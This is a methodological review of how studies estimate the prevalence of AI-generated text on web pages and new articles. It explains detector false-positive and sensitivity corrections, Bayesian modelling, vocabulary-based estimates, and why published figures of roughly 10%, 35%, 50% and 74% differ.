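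If both error rates stay constant, the correction matters less for dating adoption than you might expect from the table. Prevalence is then a linear function of the flag rate, so the correction stretches the diffusion curve vertically without moving it in time. The curve reaches the midpoint between its baseline and ceiling on the same date with or without the correction.

Estimates at the start of the curve are more sensitive to the false-positive rate than later ones. At a flag rate of 5%, a false-positive rate of 4.5% implies a prevalence of 0.7%, while a false-positive rate of 3.5% implies 2.2%, about three times as much. At a flag rate of 25%, the same change moves the estimate only from 30% to 31%.

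### The control period

Researchers have to measure a detector's false-positive rate on human text that resembles the pages they are studying. Visokay and colleagues set open Pangram's cutoff so that the detector flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On English-only web pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged 4.5%. If they had trusted the benchmark figure, they would have concluded that about 5% of English pages contained AI text in 2019.

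They instead used the 30 crawls from before January 2022 as a control period and treated nearly every flag in them as an error. Results from Pangram 4 support this assumption. When the team ran it on 20,100 pages from these crawls, it flagged none of the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged.

The control crawls are large enough to measure the error rate separately for different kinds of pages:

| Pages from 2019 to 2021 | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
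|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Most-linked tier of domains | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least-linked tier of domains | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Bilingual pages | 28.5% | 2.8% |

A researcher who subtracted 4.5% everywhere would therefore make .com pages look slightly too AI-heavy and .edu pages too human.

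Open Pangram's false-positive rate is about 1% on the early pages of Bestvater and colleagues, much lower than the 4.5% reported by Visokay and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues sampled extra pages from well-linked domains, where open Pangram makes the most mistakes. Weighting each tier by its share of all pages would lower their rate to a little over 3%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the cutoff and in how each team extracted the text. Anyone who borrows a false-positive rate from another study should check that the mix of pages, the cutoff and the text extraction match.

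A control period can't be used to measure a detector's sensitivity, because it contains almost no AI text to detect. It also reflects human writing and web design only as they were before 2022.

### The Bayesian model

The Rogan-Gladen formula treats each error rate as a single known number. Visokay and colleagues built a Bayesian model to carry the uncertainty in those rates through to the final estimate and to use two detectors at once. Such a model starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and narrows those ranges with data.

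In this model every page has a hidden true status: it either contains AI text or does not. Let $\theta$ be the probability that it does, which is also the prevalence among pages of its type. Open Pangram has sensitivity $s_P$ and false-positive rate $f_P$, and Binoculars has $s_B$ and $f_B$. The probability that both detectors flag an English page is then

$$\theta\, s_P\, s_B + (1-\theta)\, f_P\, f_B,$$

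and the probability that only open Pangram flags it is

$$\theta\, s_P\,(1-s_B) + (1-\theta)\, f_P\,(1-f_B).$$

The other two outcomes have similar expressions. Fitting the model means finding values of $\theta$ and the error rates that make the observed mix of outcomes likely.

If 25% of pages contain AI text and both detectors have the sensitivities they showed for fully AI-generated English text, a page that both detectors flag has a 99% chance of containing AI text. The chance is 60% if only open Pangram flags the page and 3% if neither does. The model uses these probabilities directly, so it doesn't need to label individual pages.

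Multiplying the rates assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. This is almost exactly true for human pages. Among 1.77 million pages from the control period, both detectors flagged 5,278, compared with the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. The assumption fails for AI text, because when one detector misses a text, the other is more likely to miss it too. Pangram 4's misses overlap even more with those of open Pangram, so the team left Pangram 4 out of the model.

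The team sorted pages into types by language, length, link tier and domain ending. Each type has its own prevalence, which follows a smooth curve over time, and its own false-positive rates, estimated mainly from the control crawls. Sensitivity comes from labelled benchmarks and varies only by detector and between English and other languages, because the benchmarks are too small for a finer breakdown. Open Pangram's benchmark sensitivity on non-English text was only 36%.

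The last step is to reweight the results to the whole crawl. If $N_c$ is the number of pages of type $c$ in a crawl and $\theta_c$ is the prevalence among them, the overall prevalence is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{\sum_c N_c\,\theta_c}{\sum_c N_c}.$$

This corrects for the deliberate oversampling of well-linked domains. The team repeated the calculation with 8,000 plausible sets of values and used the spread of the results as the margin of error around their estimate of about 24%.

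### Sensitivity after 2022

After 2022, an analyst can't tell from the flag rate alone whether sensitivity or prevalence has changed. Suppose the share of pages containing AI text stays at 20%, but sensitivity rises from 60% to 90% because people switch to chatbots whose text is easier to detect. With a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the flag rate rises from about 16% to 22%. An analyst who assumed a constant sensitivity of 60% would report that prevalence had grown from 20% to 31%.

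Collecting more pages will not show whether a detector's error rates changed after the control period, because nobody knows which of the new pages were written by humans. Visokay and colleagues therefore assumed that each rate could change once, after the control period, and then stayed constant. They also expected the change in sensitivity to be small.

They tried 16 other versions of the model to see how much their choices mattered. The 14 that kept the one-time shift and let prevalence change over time gave a final prevalence between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, the team let the error rates drift a little at every crawl. In this version, a rise in false positives accounted for most of the late rise in flags. Estimated prevalence declined towards the end of the series and finished between 9% and 22%,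 depending on how much drift the team allowed. The team could not tell from the pilot data whether this version or the one with a single shift was better.

The finding that AI text has spread faster since early 2025 therefore depends partly on assuming that false positives did not keep rising. That assumption seems reasonable, at least for large effects. Open Pangram's false-positive rate on English-only pages would need to have risen from 4.5% to more than 20% for the true prevalence on those pages to be half the published 33%.

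Sensitivity is harder to estimate. For some types of English page in the control period, the fitted model puts open Pangram's sensitivity 97 percentage points above its false-positive rate, so its sensitivity must be at least 97%. The later shift lowers it to about 93%. Both values are far above the benchmark average of 72.5%. If 72.5% were correct and nothing else changed, the estimate for English-only pages would be about 43% instead of 33%. The higher sensitivity may well be right, since open Pangram detected 94% of the texts that people wrote with current models, and the 72.5% comes mostly from older ones. But the two detectors tend to miss the same AI pages, so the model overestimates how many of the pages that neither flags are human. Visokay and colleagues expect this to bias their estimate downwards.

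### Word mixtures

Some methods estimate the AI share of a whole collection from its vocabulary, without labelling individual documents. Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed one for peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). After ChatGPT's release, certain adjectives became much more common in reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference. "Meticulous", for example, became 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence.

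The method needs two reference collections. One contains human reviews from before ChatGPT. For the other, the team gave a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. For every adjective $t$, they calculated the share of human sentences that contain it, $p(t)$, and the share of AI sentences that contain it, $q(t)$. If adjectives occur independently, the probability that a human sentence $x$ has exactly the adjectives it has is

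$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \prod_{t \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr),$$

and $Q(x)$ is the same expression with $q$ in place of $p$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sentences in a new collection are AI text, the log-likelihood of the collection is

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\bigr].$$

The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes this largest.

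Suppose the estimate uses only the word "meticulous", which appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3.5% of AI sentences and 0.44% of the sentences in a new collection. The likelihood is highest when the mixture matches the observed frequency, so the estimated share of AI sentences is $\alpha = (0.44 - 0.1)/(3.5 - 0.1) = 10\%$. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with the word as a detector that has a sensitivity of 3.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Such a poor detector would be useless for judging one review, but combining hundreds of adjectives across thousands of reviews gives a precise estimate of the overall share.

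The team tested the method on artificial collections with a known AI share, where its errors were several times smaller than those of detectors that label each text. It also needs far less computing than those detectors. The team estimated that the AI share of the text in reviews at four AI conferences was between 6.5% and 16.9%. These figures don't show how many reviewers used AI, since a result of 10% could mean that a tenth of the reviewers had AI write everything or that every reviewer had it write a tenth.

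The method works best on a narrow genre with known writing instructions. A web crawl mixes recipes, court rulings and product pages, and no single pair of reference collections fits them all. Even within one genre, a poorly matched collection of human writing can bias the estimate. If chemists in one country already used "additionally" unusually often before ChatGPT, comparing their papers with a worldwide baseline would overstate their AI use.

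*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) describes a way to test for this in scientific publications. Its authors compute the estimate with a worldwide baseline and again with a separate baseline for each country and field. They also apply the method to publications from 2021, for which the estimate should be close to zero.

### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimate AI use without the AI reference collection. They project each word's frequency forward from the years before ChatGPT could have affected it and compare the projection with its observed frequency. The idea comes from estimates of excess deaths in a pandemic.

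The gap gives a lower bound on AI use. Take a list of words that have surged. Let $h$ be the share of human abstracts that would contain at least one of them, $a$ the share of AI-assisted abstracts that do, and $r$ the share observed. Then

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r - h = \alpha\,(a - h) \le \alpha.$$

If 20% of abstracts would contain a listed word had no one used AI, but 32% do, then at least 12% of abstracts are AI-assisted. The true share could be much higher. It would be 30% if only 60% of AI-assisted abstracts contained a listed word.

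This bound requires no assumption about how AI writes, but it does depend on the projection. If scientists would have taken up the listed words anyway, or picked them up from reading AI text, the gap includes text they wrote themselves and the bound can be too high.

### Newer models

A detector learns the style of the models that existed when its developers trained it. In May 2026, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The company measured a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7 from an update.

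A study that scores every crawl with one fixed detector may therefore miss more and more AI text towards the end of the series, which could make AI use appear to level off while it is still rising. Switching to an updated detector partway through causes a sudden jump that looks like adoption. Rescoring the old pages with the new version, as Graphite did, avoids the jump.

### Short, edited and converted text

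The detector open Pangram requires at least 50 words of text. Visokay and colleagues let its false-positive rate vary with page length but had to assume the same sensitivity for every length. They estimate that AI text is about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more as on shorter ones. Some of that difference may arise because open Pangram misses more AI text on short pages.

The two families of detector perform differently on AI-edited text. In tests by Thai and colleagues, EditLens was 94% accurate at distinguishing purely human text from text with any AI involvement, while Binoculars was only 69% accurate. Light editing leaves marks. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text. But a detector that picks up such marks will also flag pages with very little AI writing. On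 AITDNA, the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had produced less than a quarter of the text. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which AI had produced more than three-quarters of the text.

Converting a document to plain text can also hide AI writing. *SnapJudge* (2026), which evaluates a detector of the same name for mathematical writing, reports that Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. Ordinary web pages contain far fewer formulas, so converting them probably hides much less AI writing.

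### Site templates and non-native writers

Open Pangram's false positives cluster within websites, which suggests that the detector often reacts to repeated elements of a site's template rather than to the writing. A control period corrects for templates that existed before 2022, but not for later ones. If a popular website builder introduced a template in 2024 that triggers the detector, thousands of sites would seem to adopt AI at about the same time.

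Visokay and colleagues could test for this cheaply by running Pangram 4 on a few thousand recent pages that open Pangram flagged and counting how many it also flags. However, the two detectors share a developer and may make some of the same errors.

People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Emi and Spero report no such bias in Pangram, but they tested their own product.

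A constant bias of this kind barely affects a trend, because it also appears in the control period and the correction removes it. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between countries. Applying the same false-positive rate to every country would overstate AI use where many people write in a second language. Those writers also have more reason to use a chatbot to polish their English, so researchers could easily mistake a real difference in AI use for detector error, or the reverse.

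Pangram noticed that its May 2026 update flagged slightly more human text as AI-generated than before when that text had gone through Google Translate. A company that machine-translates its human-written site could therefore appear to have adopted generative AI.

### Changing vocabulary

The words typical of AI text change over time. Bestvater and colleagues counted several markers on pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Their AI vocabulary list has 27 words and phrases, including "delve", "tapestry" and "underscore". The table shows uses per 10,000 words.

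| Crawls from | AI vocabulary | Em dashes |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 |
| Second half of 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 |
| First half of 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 |
| Second half of 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 |

Use of the AI vocabulary doubled within about a year and has hardly risen since early 2024. Em dashes were flat until late 2024 and then more than doubled. A researcher who relied on the word list would conclude that AI writing took off in 2023 and stalled a year later, but counting em dashes would lead them to date its arrival to 2025. The recent changes are probably sharper on the newest pages than the table shows, because each row includes pages from every year since ChatGPT's release.

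Developers may have trained newer models to use "delve" less, and those models may use more dashes. Before publishing, writers may delete words that have become notorious. People who read a lot of AI text may also have started to write like it. The counts cannot separate these explanations. The list also contains everyday words such as "key" and "significant", which people often use without AI.

If models or their users drop the typical words, sensitivity falls and the estimates come out too low. In the one-word example above, suppose AI use doubles from 10% to 20% of sentences, while newer models use "meticulous" in only 1.5% of AI-written sentences, down from 3.5%. The estimate would fall from 10% to about 8%. If people start using the typical words in their own writing, false positives rise and the estimates come out too high.

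Researchers can account for changes in the models by producing new AI reference text from each model generation. Changes in human writing are harder to measure because researchers need recent text that is certainly human, and recent archived text may be AI-written. AITDNA includes 95 texts by recruited authors who worked without AI, but all are English essays or scientific texts. Nobody has yet assembled a similar collection for ordinary web pages.

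## AI text among newly published pages

About 35% of new websites contained AI text by mid-2025, according to Dolezal and colleagues. Graphite estimated the share of new English-language articles at about 50% in the same months. These are the two main attempts to track AI text's share of new pages from before ChatGPT's release, and both series start near zero. Graphite's series has been flat since early 2025, either because publishers stopped switching to AI or because detectors started missing more AI text.

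### New websites in the Wayback Machine

Dolezal and colleagues drew 33 monthly samples from the Wayback Machine between August 2022 and May 2025. They took one page per site, removed its menus and footers, and kept only the longest paragraph. They dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English.

The estimate therefore uses one paragraph per website. Requiring at least 100 words gives the detector enough text, but it excludes every site without a paragraph that long. Chatbots tend to produce short paragraphs and lists, so the rule may well have removed more AI pages than human-written ones.

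The commercial detector Pangram 3 labelled roughly 35% of the latest pages AI-generated or AI-assisted, and almost none of those from before ChatGPT. Sampling error explains little of this difference, since the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points even if only 1,000 of the 10,000 addresses targeted each month yielded a usable paragraph.

The paper shows the fully AI-generated share only as a curve. Root Nation's *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?* gives figures for May 2025 of 17.6% fully AI-generated and 35.3% in total. Half of the total is therefore AI-assisted text, which is much harder to define. That share is oddly large, since Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles, or under 3% of those published after ChatGPT's release if all of it was in those articles. Perhaps people who set up websites polish their own drafts with AI more often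 than people who publish articles. Pangram may also have moved the boundary between its classes from one version to the next, so the current version could give a total quite different from 35%.

### The choice of detector

Before settling on Pangram 3, the team compared it with Binoculars and two other detectors, Desklib and DivEye.

| Test | Binoculars | Desklib | DivEye | Pangram 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
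| Texts of more than 50 words | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | Weaker | Perfect |
| AI text inside a web page's code | Catches 88.6%, down from 100% | Scores barely move | Scores change completely | No change |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Claude hardest | Slight trouble with Gemini | Gemini hardest | No difference |
| Older OpenAI models | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Misses the two oldest |
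| French, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish | Cutoff shifts, fails on Japanese | Reliable only on Spanish | Mostly fails | Works on all four |

Desklib came close to Pangram and did better on text from older models. The team preferred Pangram because it handled page code and other languages better. Neither reason seems very important here, since they stripped out the code before running the detector and kept only English pages. Pangram's separate class for AI-assisted text is a better reason to choose it. Still, a second run with Desklib would have been a useful check on the 35%.

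The tests were also small, with 20 AI texts and 20 human ones at each text length. A detector that misses 14% of AI texts would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

Dolezal and colleagues did not correct for detector errors, but this probably matters little. Graphite later found that Pangram flagged 1.8% of older articles and missed 1.4% of AI-generated ones. Correcting for those rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces a flag rate of 35% to an estimated prevalence of 34%. Old pages that the archive discovered late cause a larger error, which lowers the estimate. The team chose Pangram's software, then applied for and received a grant from the company to use it.

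The text itself also seems to have changed. The team ran a sentiment classifier, which isn't designed to detect AI text, on the same pages. The average positivity score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest, and months with more AI text had more positive pages (a correlation of 0.56). AI pages also resembled one another more in meaning. The monthly correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two series that both rise over time will correlate. The team found no significant link between the AI share and factual errors, outbound links, padding or uniformity of style, although most of the US adults they surveyed expected one.

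### New articles in Common Crawl

Graphite took 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl. Each had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and article markup, which is code that labels a page as an article for search engines. Graphite's classifier also had to identify each page as an article or listicle. The estimate for each quarter is the average of the three detectors' results.

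The share of AI articles reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's release. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The 50.9% figure is too close to half to support Graphite's description of it as AI articles overtaking human ones. About 39,700 of the articles date from after the release, or roughly 3,000 per quarter if they are evenly spread, so each quarterly figure has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

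The midpoint of the rise is easier to date than the moment when AI articles overtook human-written ones. If the AI share levels off at 50%, the midpoint is 25%. A straight line from zero at the release to 35.9% a year later reaches 25% in August 2023, and a curve that rises quickly and then slows reaches it in June. Mid-2023 is therefore a reasonable estimate for articles.

To measure how much AI text the detectors miss, Graphite had GPT-5 write 100-word summaries of articles from before ChatGPT. Three models then each wrote 2,000 new articles from the summaries.

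| Detector | Pre-ChatGPT articles flagged | GPT-5 articles missed | Gemini 3.1 Pro articles missed | Claude Opus 4.6 articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.35% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| Copyleaks | 1.8% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| GPTZero | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At these rates, errors would change an estimate of 50% by less than one percentage point. However, the rates come from articles that a model wrote in a single pass, and publishers may use longer prompts or edit the result.

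The first column may include some real AI text as well as errors. Graphite went by the date stated on the page, so its "old" articles could include some that the owner had rewritten with a chatbot before Common Crawl collected the copy. That would explain at least part of why Pangram 4 flagged only 0.01% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues took from crawls made in 2019 to 2021, though the two teams used different versions of Pangram. If so, the column also puts a rough upper limit of about 2% on the share of these articles that had been rewritten this way by the time of the crawl.

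### The October 2025 version

Graphite had published a similar estimate seven months earlier, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. It used 43,000 articles (the news site Axios reported 65,000) and one detector, Surfer, which flagged 4.2% of older articles as AI-written and missed 0.6% of articles by GPT-4o. The estimated AI share was 39% after a year and passed 50% in November 2024, by which time it had reached only 48% in the new version.

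Surfer flagged 4.2% of old articles as AI-written, while the three newer detectors flagged 1.7% on average. This gap in false positives can explain at most 2.5 of the 3.3 percentage points by which the two versions differ on average. The rest must come from recent articles on which the detectors disagree, and nobody knows which detectors are right about those.

The two versions also put the start of the plateau at different dates, May 2024 and early 2025. When a curve flattens gradually, a difference of a few points is enough to move the apparent start by more than half a year.

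### Why 35% and 50% can both be right

The difference in how the two studies define AI text makes the gap harder to explain. Graphite applied a stricter standard than Dolezal and colleagues, so it should have found less AI text, but it found more. The closest match to Graphite's 50% is the 17.6% of new websites that were fully AI-generated, so on comparable definitions the gap is probably much larger than it looks.

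The type of page matters more. Article markup helps a page appear in search results, so publishers who care about search traffic are the most likely to add it. They also have the strongest reason to replace writers who cost hundreds of dollars per article. Graphite's sample excludes a hand-built hobby site with no markup or date, but the Wayback sample can include it if it has one long paragraph.

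The two studies also count different things. The Wayback sample takes one page per host, while Graphite's sample gives more weight to sites that publish more articles. Suppose 350 of 1,000 new websites use AI and the other 650 do not. If the AI sites publish an average of 1.9 times as many articles per site as the others, about half of all new articles will be AI-generated. AI sites could easily publish that much more, since software can write an article in a minute.

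Bestvater and colleagues point out that their figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is also 35%. That figure averages more than three years of pages, so its match with a single month in 2025 is partly luck.

Graphite's business may also affect how it interprets its results. The agency advises companies on getting traffic from search engines and chatbots, so its finding that AI articles do poorly in search bears directly on what it sells. The raw classifications are public, but the page URLs are not, and outsiders therefore cannot check what kinds of sites are in the sample.

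### What a loose threshold does

The estimate rises to 74% if pages with any AI text are counted. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reported on 900,000 English-language pages that Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, first found with its crawler in April 2025. Like the Wayback study, the study used one page per site. The company's own detector classed 2.5% of the pages as purely AI, 25.8% as purely human and 71.7% as a mixture.

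Law also divides the mixed pages into bands by how much of the text is AI, which shows how the total depends on the cutoff. The wording suggests that the figure for each band is a percentage of the mixed pages, but it may be a percentage of all pages, so the table shows both.

| Least AI text a page needs to count | Share of pages, if bands refer to mixed pages | Share of pages, if bands refer to all pages |
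|---|---|---|
| Any | 74% | 74% |
| 11% of the page | 47% | 64% |
| 41% | 28% | 39% |
| 71% | 14% | 18% |
| All of it | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With a cutoff near the middle, the Ahrefs data give between 28% and 39%, a range that includes the 35% Dolezal and colleagues found a month later. This agreement is encouraging, but Ahrefs published no error rates for its detector and no results for pages from before ChatGPT.

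Error rates matter most when a single flagged passage is enough to count a page as containing AI text. If a human-written page has 20 passages and the detector wrongly flags each independently with a probability of 4%, the chance of at least one false flag is $1 - 0.96^{20} = 56\%$. Without a control period, there is no way to tell whether the 74% reflects widespread light use of AI, as Law believes, or is mostly error.

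### Search rankings and the plateau

In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. In Graphite's sample, the AI-generated share of articles leveled off at about half. Graphite's explanation is that publishers lost interest after noticing that AI articles attract little search traffic.

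For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Surfer classed 14% of the articles in these results as AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. Correcting for Surfer's errors makes the contrast sharper, at about 10% overall and 3% in first place. Surfer also classed 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited as AI-generated. When Graphite paired AI and human pages that appeared for the same search term, the human pages ranked higher on average.

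But that 14% isn't directly comparable with the 50% for new articles, because Google's results include articles of every age, and the old ones are almost all human-written. If 35% of the ranking articles were published after ChatGPT's release and 40% of those were AI-generated, the total would be 14% even if Google treated both kinds alike. The paired test has the same weakness, since the human-written page in a pair is often older and has had more time to collect links from other sites. Graphite acknowledges that many hidden factors affect rankings. It could control for age by comparing only articles published in the same month.

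Ahrefs reports that 86.5% of top-ranking pages contain some AI text, a higher share than among the new pages it studied. This doesn't refute Graphite's findings, because Ahrefs counts any page with some AI text. Search engines might rank pages written with AI help well and still rank wholly AI-written articles badly. Consistent with this, an older Graphite study, *AI Content & Search*, found that average positions got worse as the AI share of a page rose, and that purely AI-generated pages made up only about 3% of results.

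### Missed text and the plateau

The other possibility is that AI articles kept spreading and detectors missed the new ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula shows how bad the detectors would have to be. With a false-positive rate of 1.7%, these are the miss rates that would hold the flagged share at 50%:

| True AI share of new articles | AI articles the detectors would have to miss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 10% |
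| 60% | 18% |
| 70% | 29% |

The highest miss rate in Graphite's tests was 4.9%, for Copyleaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if all three detectors missed that much of every model's output, the true share would be only about 52%. Epoch AI recorded miss rates of 10% to 18%, but only when a model imitated a particular author's style. For a rise to 60% to go undetected, nearly every publisher of AI text would have to make a similar effort, and all three detectors would have to fail at about the same time.

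The timing also suggests that missed AI text did not cause the plateau. The growth of AI articles slowed sharply during 2024, when GPT-4o was one of the main models, and Surfer missed only 0.6% of GPT-4o's articles. Growth since then could still be a few points higher than measured because of missed text. The Pangram run on Graphite's articles was in April 2026, a month before Pangram released its fix for text from the newest models.

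Edited drafts are a bigger unknown, because Graphite did not test them. If publishers learned that raw AI articles rank badly and began editing them by hand, some would drop below the threshold and count as human. Graphite's explanation would then be right about the cause, but AI use would still be growing.

AI publishing could even have declined during the plateau. Axios notes that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. If more of them started blocking it during 2025, the AI share of the remaining articles would have risen unless AI publishing fell.

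A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on search rankings or detector errors, is that the publishers who wanted cheap articles may all have switched to AI within two years, leaving those who write for other reasons. This would make the plateau more durable than Graphite's account does, because a change in Google's rankings would not end it. Graphite has the addresses it would need to test the two explanations by following individual sites. If poor rankings are the cause, sites that published AI articles in 2023 should have cut back or closed by 2025, while other sites took up AI and kept the total steady. If the willing publishers had all switched, most of those 2023 sites should still be publishing AI articles at the same rate.

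## AI text across the whole crawlable web

People who search the web and crawlers that collect training text for language models find old pages as well as new ones. Three studies from 2026 estimate how much AI text these pages contain. For English-language pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026, one study reports 10% and another reports 33%.

### The overall level

Bestvater and colleagues got the lower figure by using open Pangram to score simple random samples of 10,000 English pages per crawl, 490,000 pages in all. The detector flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The 35% figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is less precise, with a margin of at least 2.4 points, because at most 1,500 pages in that sample had a date.

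Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, and report that the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Most pages are human-written, and any two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on nearly all of them, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, these two figures imply that each flagged roughly 5% of the pages and that only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. The total numbers of flagged pages were still close, except in the early crawls, where Pangram 3.3 flagged almost nothing.

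Visokay and colleagues produced the higher figure. They sampled up to 20,000 domains from each of 71 crawls, then sampled pages within each domain, for about 72,000 pages per crawl. They used their Bayesian model to correct for detector errors and estimate that 23.6% of pages across all languages contained AI text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%), though the share differs a lot by language.

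| Language of the page | Share of all pages | Share with AI text, August 2026 | Points gained per year, February 2023 to January 2025 | Points gained per year since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| All pages | 100% | 23.6% | 4.6 | 8.1 |

(The last row includes a few pages of unknown language.)

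The estimate for pages without English is the least reliable of these. Only one detector scored those pages, and more than half of them are in languages that none of the team's test sets cover. The estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across alternative versions of the model that let the detectors' error rates shift after 2021 and AI use change over time, while the English-only estimate stayed between 32.2% and 33.6%.

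The results for bilingual pages deserve more scrutiny than they have received. When each row is weighted by its share of pages, bilingual pages account for almost half of the overall acceleration, about 1.6 of the 3.5 points. Open Pangram also makes the most mistakes on these pages, flagging 28.5% of them before 2022. If that rate had risen to 35% and the model had not accounted for the increase, the estimate for bilingual pages would be about 8 points too high. The acceleration on English-only pages is more reliable, because the error rate there started at 4.5%.

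### Where AI text is most common

Both teams find far more AI text on commercial sites than on university and government sites.

| Domain ending | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2021 | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
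| .gov | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The Pew columns show the uncorrected share of English pages that the detector flagged, and the last column shows corrected estimates for all languages. In the Pew data, the rate for .com is about ten times the rates for .edu and .gov, but this ratio depends on very few flagged pages, about 16 on .edu and 5 on .gov in early 2026. In the corrected estimates, the ratio is closer to five. Differences in language, page length and link tier explain part of the gap, but most of it remains. If every domain ending had the same mix of all three, the estimates would be 26.4% for .com, 7.5% for .gov and 7.0% for .edu.

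AI text is also less common on well-linked domains. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the most-linked tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% for the least-linked tier, which includes the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least-linked tiers account for 78.8% of the total increase since December 2021, mainly because they contain 70.5% of pages. AI text also spread faster in those tiers, rising 24 percentage points compared with 16 elsewhere.

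A count of pages probably overstates how much AI text people see, because it gives a page on a little-known site as much weight as one on a major site. Weighting by PageRank is a rough alternative, since PageRank approximates how often someone who clicks links at random would land on each domain. The most-linked tier has about 30% of the total PageRank. Weighting the tiers this way would put the AI share between 16% and 21%, depending on the exact AI shares in the middle tiers. But real visitors use search engines rather than clicking at random, and the findings for search results are less reassuring.

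### Websites that are mostly AI-written

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites instead of pages. They aimed to identify sites where most of the informational text is AI-generated, without counting sites where people write the text and use AI to polish it. They sampled 1.3 million sites that Common Crawl had archived between January 2020 and July 2026. They kept English pages with at least 200 tokens of ordinary prose and dropped pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the same site. The method needs at least 15 such pages per site, and only 117,069 sites (9% of the sample) had enough.

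The team ran Binoculars on the 15 pages from each site and gave the nine deciles of the scores to a simple classifier, which labelled the site. Using many pages helps because a detector's mistakes on individual pages tend to average out. The team tested this on sites whose main text they had replaced with the output of eight language models. In nine out of ten trials, the classifier missed at most 1.5% of these sites with 15 pages each, compared with 15.2% with one page. It wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of real sites from 2014. It also labelled as human-written at least 325 of 328 sites whose human text a model had polished.

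Among sites that first appeared in the data in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly AI-written. The share was 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for the first half of 2026. Each figure covers only sites new to the data in that half-year, so the series is closer to a flow share than to a stock share. Of all 117,069 sites, 7.3% were mostly AI-written.

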